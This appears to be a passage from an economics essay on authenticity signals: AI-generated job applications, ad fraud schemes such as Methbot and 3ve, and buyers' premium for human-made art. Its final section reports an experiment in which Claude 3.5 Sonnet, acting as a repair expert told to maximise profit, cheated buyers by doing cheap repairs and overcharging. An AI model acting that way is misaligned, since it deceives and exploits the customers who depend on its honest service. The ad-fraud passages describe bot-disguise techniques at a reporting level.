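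LinkedIn sells a similar flag to its premium members and has tested daily limits on its quickest form of application. Freelancer.com limits bids to 6 a month for free members, 50 for $4.99 and 100 for $8.95. A price of nine or ten cents a bid deters hardly anyone. About 0.6% of bids win and the average winning bid is about $108, so a bid is worth about 64 cents before the cost of doing the work. The limits probably deter more bids than the price does. But between the two periods in Galdin and Silbert's data, applications per account rose by only 23%, while the number of accounts per job rose by 76%. A limit per account can't do much about the growth in accounts, whether the new ones belong to new people or to existing users.

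Some employers have stopped advertising jobs. Wilkins reports for Futurism that The Markup, a news site, received so many fake applications for an engineering job that it switched to word of mouth, after which it received few fakes. It found an engineer, but from a smaller pool. In Akerlof's account of India, outside investors relied on people they knew for the same reason.

### Newcomers without a record

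Both of these retreats hurt people without contacts or reviews. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, even before ChatGPT, a worker who had never won a job on Freelancer.com had to bid about $87 less than a highly rated one to be equally attractive to an employer who thought them equally able. A careful proposal was one of the few ways to make up the difference, but employers now give proposals less weight and reputation more. Cui and colleagues warn that this shift may favour established workers.

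The evidence on how newcomers fared after ChatGPT is mixed. Before its release, they sent 12.5% of applications but only 8% of those that employers appear to have considered. Afterwards, they sent 20.7% of applications and 15% of those considered, so their chance of being considered rose slightly relative to other applicants'. These figures don't show whether newcomers got the work.

Elsewhere, graduates are the obvious newcomers. In Britain, they sent more than 1.2 million applications last year for fewer than 17,000 graduate roles, Royle reports. In the United States, unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Weaker signals from applications may have contributed, but AI may also be doing the work juniors used to do. A US Census Bureau working paper, *You’re (not) Hired*,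 found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the places and industries most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. This concentration suggests that AI is replacing junior workers, though the most exposed industries may also be the ones where written applications matter most.

AI also helps some outsiders. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in hiring and start-up investing in which some applicants could use ChatGPT. In the paper's published version, access to ChatGPT lowered the accuracy of employers' and investors' choices by 4% to 9% overall but raised it for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, probably because clumsy English had hidden their ability.

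Galdin and Silbert suggest contracts that begin with short, exploratory hires, which would let newcomers show what they can do. But paying three applicants $20 each for a small test would use up more than half the price of a $113 job. Applicants could also have an agent do the test. That matters less than it does for a cover letter, because a worker who passes a coding test with an agent's help can do the paid job the same way.

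## What does ad fraud show about paying for human attention?

An advertiser who buys views online rarely learns whether anybody was looking, whereas an employer eventually sees the work of the applicant it hires. Click fraud is as old as search advertising, according to *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), so advertisers were buying attention they couldn't verify long before AI agents existed.

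### An auction while the page loads

When someone opens a news article, the publisher offers the page's advertising space through a selling platform. The platform sends out a bid request describing the page and the visitor, with details such as the site's name, browser type and IP address. Buying platforms check the request against what their advertisers want and bid, usually with a price per thousand impressions (CPM). The best bid wins, and the advert appears with the article. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), by Google and the fraud-detection firm White Ops (now HUMAN Security), reports that billions of these auctions take place each day. Each takes milliseconds, and a space can go through several before an advertiser buys it.

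Bidders see only a description of the page and the visitor. That description may be incomplete, because the protocol that the platforms share recommends including the visitor's internet address and browser type but doesn't require them.

If an advertiser pays $5 for a thousand views, the buying platform might keep 75 cents, the selling platform another 75 cents, and a firm that checks for bots 10 cents, which leaves $3.40 for the publisher. Each of the four would earn just as much if software did the viewing.

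Intermediaries that charge percentage fees profit from fraud when advertisers underestimate it. If 200 of the thousand views are fake and the advertiser knows it, the advertiser pays $4 for the lot. If the platforms remove the fakes, the advertiser pays $4 for the remaining 800 views, so the fees are the same. But if the advertiser believes that only 100 views are fake, the price is $4.50, and everyone in the chain shares the extra 50 cents. The advertisers in Hasan's model know what share of views is worthless, but real ones have to guess. Filtering costs money, and an exchange that filters well can charge more only if buyers notice.

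Mikko Kotila, a computer scientist who has studied ad fraud, told the *Financial Times* that middlemen "are either ignorant of the fraud or they are an accomplice to it". They may also have no reason to look for fraud.

Fraudsters can sell fake visitors to publishers who want a bigger audience, or sell advertising space that doesn't exist. The *Financial Times* was a victim of the second kind of fraud. It did not sell its space in automated markets, but found FT.com space for sale on 25 exchanges, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), an academic review. The fake video slots outnumbered the real ones by 30 to one.

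### Methbot and 3ve

Aleksandr Zhukov ran the second kind of fraud from September 2014 to December 2016. His company, Media Methane, posed as an advertising network and took payment to place adverts, mostly videos, on well-known sites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, he rented more than 2,000 data-centre servers and programmed them to load the adverts on blank pages, which he claimed belonged to *The New York Times* and more than 6,000 other publishers.

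The servers also had to pass as people. The software simulated mouse movements, scrolled, stopped videos halfway, got past captchas and appeared to be logged into Facebook. Zhukov leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of major American internet providers, so each server could pass for about 380 homes and offices.

Victims paid more than $7 million. If all the servers ran for the whole 28 months, each brought in about $125 a month. Zhukov had to pay rent and programmers out of that, but he still made more than $4.8 million. When prosecutors announced charges against him and seven others in 2018, they alleged that the group had falsified billions of ad views, MeriTalk reported. If that means at least two billion, advertisers paid at most about $3.50 per thousand views.

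White Ops exposed the scheme, known as Methbot, in 2016. Police arrested Zhukov in Bulgaria two years later. After a three-week trial in 2021, a judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million.

While Google and White Ops were assessing the damage from Methbot, they noticed a minor botnet that grew in 2017 into the operation they named 3ve (pronounced "Eve"). One of its three branches ran in data centres, another hid on home computers infected with malware, and the third combined the two. At its peak, 3ve controlled over a million internet addresses and had up to 700,000 infected computers active at once. It counterfeited more than 10,000 websites and sold ad space through more than 60,000 accounts.

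These accounts and internet addresses were pseudonyms that were easy to replace. Blocking the addresses would only have interrupted 3ve, because its operators kept finding new ones, so the investigators watched quietly while they assembled a group of nearly 20 partners. *Industry collaboration leads to takedown of the “3ve” ad fraud operation* (Bjorke, 2018) reports that 3ve's bid requests fell almost to zero within 18 hours once the partners acted together. Infosecurity Magazine's *Killing 3ve* reported at the time that three of the eight men charged were under arrest abroad and the rest were at large.

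The ad fraud operation 3ve generated between 3 billion and 12 billion bid requests a day at its peak. Prosecutors said the scheme involving infected computers earned more than $29 million from 1.7 million machines, or about $17 each. If the peak had lasted only a month, the lower figure would mean 90 billion requests, and $29 million would be about 32 cents per thousand. Most of the fake requests must have earned nothing, and Google and White Ops warn that growth in requests doesn't imply equal growth in charges to advertisers. Multiplying bot traffic by the usual price of an advert will therefore overstate the loss, perhaps many times over.

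### Checking the seller and checking the visitor

The ad industry's simplest remedy is ads.txt, a public file in which a website lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space. If Media Methane offered a buyer space on a newspaper's site, the buyer could check the newspaper's file and see that Media Methane was not listed. By November 2018, more than 620,000 domains had such a file.

Ads.txt makes it harder to impersonate a publisher, but it can't show whether a visitor is human. Ad space on a real newspaper's site passes the check even when the visitors are bots, because the seller is genuine. A fraudster can also set up a real but worthless website, publish an accurate ads.txt file for it and send bots there. Of the claims that people call authentic, ads.txt checks the seller's identity but not the visitor's presence.

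Certification and refunds followed. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry body, certifies companies against fraud, and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, which represents online media and advertising companies, required all its members to be certified by the middle of 2018. Google began refunding advertisers for invalid traffic detected up to 30 days after the monthly bill.

Invalid traffic is officially divided into two kinds. General invalid traffic, such as traffic from known crawlers and data centres, can be caught with a list or a simple rule. Sophisticated invalid traffic, such as Methbot's, imitates humans and takes more analysis to find. The Media Rating Council, which accredits audience measurement firms, requires them all to remove general invalid traffic from their counts but only encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind. A firm can therefore be accredited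 without being able to detect an operation like Methbot, although the three best-known verification firms, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security, are accredited for both kinds.

The 18-hour drop is the most dramatic before-and-after measurement here, but it measures the end of one operation. 3ve's requests were only a small percentage of the industry's total, so its disappearance would hardly have changed the overall fraud rate. Comparing rates from different years and vendors also can't show whether the remedies worked. The measurement firm Pixalate estimated in 2018 that 10% to 15% of automated desktop advertising was invalid. Search Engine Journal's *AI Max Is Sending Retailers 72% More Invalid Traffic* (2026) reports rates between about 2% and 8%, based on 414 million retail ad clicks counted by Lunio, which sponsors the page. Pixalate counted adverts on many sorts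 of site and Lunio counted clicks on retailers' adverts, so the lower rates are not evidence of progress.

### Bots that announced themselves

Some of the most damaging evidence about verification concerns bots that don't try to deceive. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (March 2025) drew on more than seven years of records from three crawlers that visit websites for harmless purposes such as archiving. One of them, HTTP Archive, identifies itself as a bot on every visit and has been on the industry's own list of known bots since 2013.

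Adalytics, which analyses advertising data for large companies, found adverts from thousands of brands in the pages these crawlers had recorded. They included US Navy adverts whose code referred to DoubleVerify's bot-avoidance service, and thousands of healthcare.gov adverts that Google had served to bots in data centres. An IAS tool for publishers labelled 17% of visits by declared bots and 77% of visits by undeclared bots as human. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist quoted by PPC Land, compared spotting declared bots to telling a person from a sock puppet holding a sign that says it is a sock puppet. The IAS tool correctly identified a bot on a quilting blog, but two advertising platforms still showed the bot an advert for a Nashville music venue.

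Two weeks later the accreditor, the Media Rating Council, replied in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) that its rules require firms to remove bots from the count after an advert has run, not to stop the advert from appearing. The rules also advise caution about blocking in advance, because a fraudster whose bots can't get adverts learns which disguises fail and can try others. Verification firms only supply the information, and the buying and selling platforms decide whether to use it. A platform may mark a view as invalid, let the advert run to avoid revealing that it has detected the bot, and leave the view out of the total. The council suspects that this could explain a large majority of what Adalytics saw.

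That is a good answer to the charge that the firms can't recognise bots, at least for the audited services. IAS had not yet submitted its advance filter for audit, and the publisher tool with the 17% error rate wasn't audited either. But the argument about tipping off fraudsters is weak for crawlers that identify themselves. The council itself says platforms could check the public lists of known bots with minimal risk.

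The reply also leaves open who paid, because the council audits counts and doesn't see bills. Adalytics says that records from some advertisers suggest they paid for adverts shown to bots, but it doesn't estimate how many, and it cautions against blaming any one company in the chain. DoubleVerify's *Key Takeaways from DV’s Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* calls the findings inaccurate. Three sources on the buying side told AdExchanger that refunds were partly beside the point because, whatever happens afterwards, buyers pay IAS and DoubleVerify a portion of their CPMs for filtering. Many advertisers can't check this themselves because they never receive records detailed enough to show which views came from a data centre.

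### Why the loss estimates disagree

Estimates of what ad fraud costs advertisers range from millions of dollars to more than a hundred billion. Adalytics collects several, including those of the World Federation of Advertisers and, in the United States, the Association of National Advertisers. Birchall (2026) gives the latest estimate from Juniper Research, a forecasting firm, in *How to save the internet*.

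| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US prosecutors | Payments in the Methbot and infected-computer schemes, over several years | $7 million and $29 million |
| Interactive Advertising Bureau, 2015 | Annual US losses to ad fraud of every kind | $8.2 billion |
| Pixalate, 2018 | Automated desktop advertising | 10% to 15% invalid |
| eMarketer, 2019 | Range of other people's recent estimates | $6.5 billion to $19 billion |
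| World Federation of Advertisers | Forecast of worldwide fraud by 2025 | Over $50 billion |
| Juniper Research, 2019 | Daily losses, with a forecast for 2023 | $51 million a day, then $100 billion a year |
| Juniper Research, latest | Worldwide losses in 2025, with a forecast for 2030 | $56 billion, then over $131 billion |

Juniper's forecasts are inconsistent. Losses of $51 million a day, or $18.6 billion a year, would have had to grow by about 52% a year to reach $100 billion by 2023. The Association of National Advertisers was still repeating the $100 billion figure in 2022. Juniper later estimated that losses had reached only $56 billion in 2025, which implies growth of 20% a year, and its forecast for 2030 assumes another 18.5% a year. The federation's forecast for 2025 came close to Juniper's later figure, but both are estimates, as nobody has counted the money.

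The definitions differ too. The Media Rating Council avoids the word "fraud" because it implies intent, and some invalid traffic, such as a search engine's crawler, isn't meant to deceive. Of the $8.2 billion in the Interactive Advertising Bureau's estimate, $4.6 billion came from invalid traffic, and only 30% of that came from adverts sold by the view. Paying for fake views therefore cost about $1.4 billion, or 2.3% of the $59.6 billion that advertisers spent. The other 70% came from adverts paid for by the click or by some later action, so advertisers who stopped paying by the view were still exposed to invalid traffic.

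An estimate also depends on whether it counts views that nobody paid for. Google doesn't charge advertisers for automated clicks it detects, and it credits them where possible if it detects the clicks late, according to its *Invalid clicks*. Lunio says a retailer who spends $10 million with a 5% invalid rate wastes around $500,000, but any part Google had already credited would not be a loss. Google has shown advertisers a summary of estimated savings and credits for invalid traffic since November 2026, according to *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Osmundson, 2026). The summary is useful, but it covers only the invalid traffic that Google, which sells the adverts, has caught.

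The Association of National Advertisers studied ten billion adverts bought by 49 of its members over two months. People remember the extreme case of one advertiser that had 37% of a campaign served to bots, rather than the average. The review *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* points out that detection firms may exaggerate fraud to win customers, while sellers of advertising may understate it to keep theirs. It describes the true amount of fraud as difficult or impossible to measure.

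The court records are a useful check because a jury examined the evidence behind the Methbot figure. Methbot was probably the largest known operation of its time, and one branch of 3ve was as big. If everything that prosecutors attributed to the two schemes had fallen in a single year, it would have come to $36 million. The lowest figure in eMarketer's range is about 180 times that. Many other schemes probably escaped notice, and prosecutors charge only what they can prove. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?* that the two cases were probably a small part of the total. Even so, the gap is a good reason to distrust the high estimates.

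### What would an advertiser pay for a human?

Google and White Ops describe fraud operations as forging two things that advertisers want, human audiences and premium publishers. The price of advertising space in a respected newspaper covers both, along with the readers' income and interests, so the gap between that price and an obscure website's is not purely an authenticity premium.

Fraud rates limit how much of a newspaper's higher ad price can be due to its readers being human. Suppose a newspaper earns $10 per thousand views, all of them human, and the open market pays $2. If 15% of open-market views are fake, the top of Pixalate's range, a thousand human views there cost $2.35. Human readers then account for 35 cents of the $8 gap, and the other $7.65 pays for the audience and the setting. Fakes would have to make up 80% of open-market views to explain the whole gap. Even at 37%, the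 rate for that one campaign, a thousand human views would cost only $3.17.

A high price is also poor evidence that viewers are human because, according to eMarketer, fraudsters target expensive adverts. The counterfeit FT.com video slots are an example. A buyer who moves to premium space to avoid bots needs to be sure that the space is what the seller says it is.

The fee for bot filtering is a more direct price for humanness. Some large brands told Adalytics that they spend millions of dollars a year on it. The value of a filter, like that of any imperfect check, depends on how many bots arrive. The Arena Group, which publishes *Parade* and *TheStreet*, told Adalytics that bots make up 25% to 30% of its visits, and sometimes more than 40%. If bots make up 25% of views and a thousand human views are worth $5, a thousand unfiltered views are worth $3.75. A filter that let through 17% of bots,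 as the IAS publisher tool did with declared ones, would raise that to $4.73, so an advertiser should pay up to 98 cents per thousand views for it. A filter that let through 77% would raise the value only to $3.98, so it would be worth at most 23 cents. These error rates come from three harmless crawlers, so they may not apply to bots built to commit fraud.

The Arena Group blocks declared bots, but Adalytics observed other publishers, including *The Washington Post* and *USA Today*, showing them adverts. The Arena Group says blocking bots costs it nothing in the long run, because advertisers leave publishers they no longer trust. It did not claim that advertisers pay it more for an audience with fewer bots, which is the reward that would persuade less scrupulous publishers to block them too.

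### Agents that shop for a real customer

The ad trade classifies views on the assumption that a view by software is worthless. That assumption fails for AI agents that shop for people, and these agents have suddenly become much more common. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agent traffic on the sites HUMAN Security protects was 2.6 times as high in October 2026 as in September, and roughly eight times as high as in August. Most of the rise comes from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September. Muse sent 59% of October's agent requests, and Meta says that more than 10 million people have set it up. Other counts give Muse different shares because they cover different periods and types of agent.

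These agents mostly browse. In October, 85% of their requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout. Checkout's share had been 2.3% over the whole of 2025, according to HUMAN Security, so agents have not become more likely to buy. The number of checkout requests still roughly doubled in October because total traffic grew so much. Shops sell advertising on the same product and search pages that agents mostly visit.

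DoubleVerify's *Swat That Bot?* (2025) describes a test in which a researcher asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy body lotion. Comet made dozens of clicks and searches on the way to the checkout. Software made every click, but it was acting for a real customer. The post also reports that AI bots accounted for up to 15% of clicks in unprotected media, though most of those clicks came from crawlers and scrapers rather than shopping agents, and DoubleVerify sells the protection.

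Current practice counts the shopper's agent as invalid traffic. HUMAN Security classifies agents as general invalid traffic if they identify themselves and as sophisticated invalid traffic if they hide, according to *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026). In February the company was filtering tens of millions of AI-related bid requests a week, while 3ve at its peak had sent at least 3 billion a day. Azad and Waters concluded that agents were not yet a main driver of abuse compared with older kinds of fraud. Muse arrived seven months later, but a growing number of honest shoppers wouldn't change that conclusion.

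These rules reward concealment. A publisher earns nothing when an agent identifies itself as software, because the filter removes its view, but earns the full price when the agent looks like an ordinary browser. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Atlas browser could drain ad budgets by mimicking human clicks* reports a warning from the software company Search Atlas that clicks by OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, look just like a person's. If so, a retailer pays nothing for a click by an agent that identifies itself and the full rate for a click by one that doesn't, even if both buy the lotion.

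DoubleVerify wants to treat AI agents that act for consumers as a third category of traffic, separate from humans and worthless bots. Its AI verification service, announced in late 2025, is meant to exclude the bots but include the agents, according to MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic*. In AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human*, the company's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, argues that "invalid traffic" is the wrong label for such agents. He has a product to sell, but his argument is sound when the agent chooses the brand. It is weaker when an advert is meant to make a person remember a product, such as a perfume, because showing the advert to an agent does not do that.

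The Media Rating Council, which accredits audience measurement, lists adverts seen by "human-involved" agents as a grey area in its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026). It expects to finish its new AI standards in early 2027. Any new category for these adverts will need a way to prove that an agent is acting for a real customer. Otherwise, fraudsters like Zhukov could pass off their bots as shopping agents.

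### Why advertisers kept buying

Online advertising's own trade bodies say it has been losing around a tenth of its revenue to fraud for years, yet the market hasn't unravelled. Publishers can show one more advert at almost no cost, so unlike the flat inspectors, they don't withdraw when bots push the price down. Advertisers can also judge a campaign by what it sells. If a thousand views bring in $6 of profit, an advertiser can pay $5 for them without knowing how many were human. Fraud then works like a tax, much of which falls on honest publishers, as in Hasan's model.

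A market can bear that tax for a long time, particularly when most of the firms able to reduce it earn a percentage of spending. The prison sentences may not have changed fraudsters' calculations either, since Google and White Ops admit that the risk of losing money had never deterred fraudsters from starting another operation. Advertisers pay verification fees and still face a tolerable level of fraud, and how high that level is remains in dispute.

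Agents test that tolerance because they raise the invalid count on honest sites. In late 2025 a mid-sized buyer stopped all its spending on Salon, an online magazine, after IAS flagged a rise in invalid traffic caused by AI agents, according to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for many publishers, told Digiday that he had not found enough of this traffic to worry about and thought the fear was greater than the problem. But Salon's buyer stopped paying for human views too, rather than cutting its bid by the agents' share. Justin Wohl, who works for Salon, said the buyer could have refused to pay for the agents' views and kept buying the others. That would have required both sides to trust the same count.

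## Do buyers pay more for human work?

An advertiser wants human viewers because people buy things and most bots don't. It is less obvious why a publisher would pay a person $400 to draw a book cover if a generated one would sell as many copies.

Researchers usually study this by keeping the object the same and changing only what they tell people about its maker. McGurk and Khachaturov build on two such findings. In 2015 Fuchs, Schreier and Van Osselaer found that a "handmade" label made people value a product more, because the label suggested that somebody had put care into it. In 2023 Bellaiche and colleagues found that people valued the same artwork more when the label credited a human.

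*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped write it. They also found it less authentic, which accounted for at least part of the drop. But lower ratings don't necessarily mean that readers would pay less.

### Saying and paying

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, but they didn't have to spend any money. In UBC's *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity*, people also said they would pay more for works they believed a human had made, and this bias was stronger among those who think only humans can be creative. If the premium depends on that belief, only some buyers will pay it.

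Abel and Johnson, an economist and a scholar of Russian at Bowdoin College, put money into the question. They had ChatGPT-4 write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, according to Stuff (2025), and gave it to a nationally representative sample of 654 people. Some readers saw a label crediting a human and others a label crediting AI. As Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, report, the AI label lowered readers' opinion of the story, but it didn't change how long they spent reading or how much money and work they would give up to reach the end. Many consumers seem unwilling "to put their money where their beliefs are", they wrote in a passage quoted by Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*

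If the labels were split evenly, each group had about 330 readers, enough to detect a gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation but not a smaller one. The result also may not apply to choosing a book in a shop, because someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it.

In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, participants conceded that AI art showed as much skill and nuance as human art, yet in one exercise they valued AI-labelled art 62% less than human-labelled art. The gap appeared only when people saw the two kinds of work together. The research paper, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, presents this as human work gaining value from the comparison.

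This may explain why Abel and Johnson found no difference in payment, since each of their readers saw only one label. It also works against sites such as Cara that admit only human work, because they remove the contrast that makes buyers willing to pay extra. The gap in what buyers will pay should be largest on a site that shows labelled human and AI pictures side by side. Search results on a large freelance site already show both together, but the labels are missing or unreliable.

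### Bidding with real money

The strongest evidence of a premium for human work comes from auctions that Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, reported in March 2026. Bidders paid real money, and the rules gave them no reason to bid more or less than a work was worth to them. As McGurk and Khachaturov describe the results, people bid less for art they believed involved AI, and even a little AI involvement lowered bids sharply.

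Buyers seem to pay more for human work partly because they like owning what others can't have. In an earlier experiment, Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that willingness to pay for an identical good roughly doubled once people learned that a random group of others would be barred from buying it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*. Exclusivity raised bids for human-made art by 44% but for AI-generated art by only 21%, according to *What Will Be Scarce?*, a summary of an essay by Imas. Bidders apparently assume that the software could always make another copy, even if the seller promises that it won't.

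If exclusivity drives much of the premium, the premium should be largest for commissions and originals, and smaller for an e-book, a song or a stock image that anyone can buy. The publisher's cover falls in between, because the drawing is unique but every reader gets a copy. This is an extrapolation from art auctions, and music fans may care a great deal who is singing even though millions of others can stream the same track.

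Another set of auctions should show whether buyers still pay more for human work when they don't see AI work alongside it. *Valuing AI Art* (2024), the plan for a study with ethics approval from Newcastle University, first uses an online survey to choose pictures that people can't reliably sort into human and AI, then sells them in a laboratory. In the study's second round, scheduled for June and July 2026, each participant gets £12 and bids against three others in ten auctions for artworks or mugs printed with haiku. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so participants have no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. Each participant bids either on human works or on AI works, so a higher price for the human ones could not come from seeing both.

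The experimental results also conflict on whether people mark human work up or AI work down. *Struggle Premium* interprets the results of Bellaiche and colleagues as a markup on human art, not a markdown on AI art, while Mandel and Imas describe a markdown. If Mandel and Imas are right, a label mostly restores the price that everyone used to get, as the translators' badges did.

### From the laboratory to the market

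McGurk and Khachaturov call the extra that buyers pay for verified human work a "human-provenance premium". They expect it wherever a buyer wants a person for reasons of attention, origin or accountability. Their stronger prediction is that some human work will become a status good, like a luxury handbag, whose high price attracts buyers. They argue that credibly human work stands out because AI makes everything else abundant, and that verifying human work is expensive, which raises its price and adds to its status.

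Their own summary of the evidence is more cautious. They rate the claim that human-origin labels raise willingness to pay as supported "in bounded domains", and acknowledge that nobody has systematically documented demand that rises with price. They also know of no lasting premium in an actual market, though the studies establish preconditions for one.

Sales so far don't show whether buyers pay more for human work. Christie's first auction of AI art, held in early 2025, took $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). An animation by Refik Anadol, already a well-known digital artist, sold for $277,200, 38% of the total. Fourteen of the 34 lots drew no qualifying bid or sold for less than Christie's minimum estimate, according to AFP's *Christie's first AI art auction sees hits... and plenty of misses* (2025). The sale included no similar human works, so these prices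 can't show whether buyers pay less for AI art, and Anadol's result is better evidence of the value of his name than of demand for AI art.

An AI model called Keke generated the picture for one lot, *Golden Breath*, and a group of British painters then copied it by hand in acrylic and oil on linen. This turned a file that anyone could duplicate into a single object, and Mandel and Imas's bidders paid extra for that exclusivity. But if those bidders were right about contamination, the hand-painting would not have recovered the full value of a human work.

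Imas's main example is Starbucks. His essay, republished as MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), describes how the company spent years automating its cafes, decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay. The ceramic cups and seats have nothing to do with people making the coffee. Starbucks also made these changes together and did not sell a barista's attention separately, so the example can't show how much customers would pay for it.

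Imas expects spending on such human goods to grow because people want different things as they get richer. In *What Will Be Scarce?*, he relies on an estimate that rising incomes explain more than 75% of past shifts in spending between sectors. McGurk and Khachaturov doubt that incomes will rise for enough people. If AI reduces the share of income that goes to workers, the customers for human work will mostly be the wealthy and institutions that need a human to take responsibility. The label experiments can't show which forecast is right because they measure what a bidder pays for one picture, not how many people could afford a human illustrator.

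A better field test would copy the eBay postcard experiment. One seller could offer matched pairs of human-made prints, certifying one print in each pair and leaving the other unlabelled. The seller could then repeat the sale on sites with different amounts of AI work. That would show how large the premium is and whether it grows as AI work spreads.

### What a false label costs

Buyers can rarely verify a human-made label by looking at the work. In the studies reviewed in *Unlimited Editions* (2025), people identified AI-generated art only slightly better than chance. In several studies, people tended to prefer the AI pictures when none were labelled. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. A false human-made label on a good generated picture therefore confirms what buyers already believe.

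This makes human origin harder to certify than the condition of a baseball card. A grader can examine the card's corners, but a finished picture may contain no trace of how it was made, so a certifier has to learn something about the work while it is happening. Content Credentials, a technical standard for recording a file's history, can list edits and AI use. McGurk and Khachaturov point out that such a record doesn't establish whether the worker contributed meaningfully. Watching the worker constantly would come closer to establishing that, but they reject it as surveillance.

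They state the condition for an honest label in Spence's terms:

cost of a false label > premium > cost of a true label

Suppose a generated cover can pass as a drawing. In the publisher's market, an unlabelled cover sells for $120 and a credibly human one for $400, so the label adds $280. An illustrator will gladly spend an extra hour, worth perhaps $30, filming the work to earn that premium. If the certifier exposes one false label in twenty, lying is unprofitable only when getting caught costs the cheat more than $5,600. An illustrator with a long-standing name might lose that much in future work, but the operator with dozens of profiles loses only an account that costs a few cents. A stake like the flat inspector's would give that operator more to lose.

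McGurk and Khachaturov argue that logic helps protect the human-made label, because an AI-made object can't truthfully carry it. But sellers can still profit from false labels. McGurk and Khachaturov concede that better imitation lowers the cost of lying just as AI raises the premium for human work, so lying will become profitable unless verification keeps up.

The contamination effect gives honest makers a reason to mislead buyers too. If an illustrator uses AI to try out three colour schemes, then draws the cover by hand and says so, buyers like Mandel and Imas's bidders may take away most of the $280. An illustrator who doesn't mention the AI loses nothing unless somebody finds out. McGurk and Khachaturov want certificates that list who made the final decisions, who is liable and which stages used AI. That is a sensible way to describe how people work, but bidders who treat human origin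 as all or nothing may take any mention of AI to mean the work isn't human.

Many visual artists can still truthfully claim to work without AI. Only 22% of visual arts businesses in Britain had adopted generative AI, compared with 51% of the wider creative sector, according to a government report cited by Art Basel. Art Basel nevertheless expects most future art to involve both people and machines. The claim is harder for writers to make. When the newsletter platform Substack announced that it would scan posts with Pangram, an AI-text detector, one of its writers published *On Substack and AI*, about reconsidering whether to stay. The writer had used AI to code tools for organising research notes. A detector examines the finished text, so readers can't learn much from it about that kind of help, and McGurk and Khachaturov warn against treating detection as proof of who did the work.

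### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

Unlike the publisher, who knows what a cover is for, someone with a broken boiler may not know whether it needs a new sensor or a new heat exchanger, and may never learn whether the repair was necessary. Doctors, lawyers and mechanics also sell what economists call credence goods. AI now gives advice in many of these markets, so the buyer has to decide whom to trust before the work begins.

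Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran an online market game with real payments in which four experts compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap repair costs the expert 2 points and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A fixed problem is worth 10 points to the buyer. Experts post their prices first, and a buyer who picks an expert must accept that expert's repair and pay the bill. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6 points.

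An expert can cheat by doing the cheap repair on a big problem, doing the expensive repair on a small one, or billing for the expensive repair after doing the cheap one. With no rules, a selfish expert always does the cheap repair and charges the higher price, p. This fixes the buyer's problem half the time, so a visit is worth 5 − p to the buyer on average. Staying away pays 1.6 and prices are whole numbers, so nobody should come if p is above 3. At a price of 3, trade continues, but half of all problems go unfixed.

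Erlei compared this with two rules. The first lets buyers see which repair the expert did, so experts can't bill for work they skipped. The second, liability, requires the expert to fix the problem, though the expert can still overcharge.

In one experiment, about 300 people played experts and 305 played buyers. The experts were more honest than theory predicts, although roughly 30% of them intended to cheat at least one buyer. About 600 other buyers faced AI experts, all versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. The AI experts had instructions to earn as much as possible for a human owner. With no rules, 66% of the buyers who faced human experts approached one, compared with 44% to 50% of those who faced AI experts. Price alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the AI version that charged 5 points attracted no more buyers than the versions that charged 7.

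When liability meant buyers could rely on getting their problem fixed, whether the expert was human or AI no longer affected their decision to approach one. Between 77% and 78% did so in either case.

Buyers were right to be cautious without liability, because the AI always did the cheap repair. With no rules it also charged the higher price, and buyers facing the version that had read only the instructions earned 3.6 points per group of four. They would have earned 6.4 if they had all stayed away. Liability brought buyers back, but that version still charged 8 points, and its buyers earned about 3.3 points less per group than buyers with human experts, while the experts earned 6.6 more. A version that had seen records of simulated markets charged 6, so its buyers did better than those with human experts.

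### Telling buyers what the AI is for

The AI cheated because of its instructions, or because it had none. Erlei ran simulations in which AI models played both sides, and changed the one line of the expert's prompt that gave it an objective.

| Objective in the AI expert's prompt | No rules | Buyer sees which repair was done | Expert liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
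| Maximise its own payoff | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
| Be fair between expert and buyer | Mostly honest | Honest about half the time | Honest |
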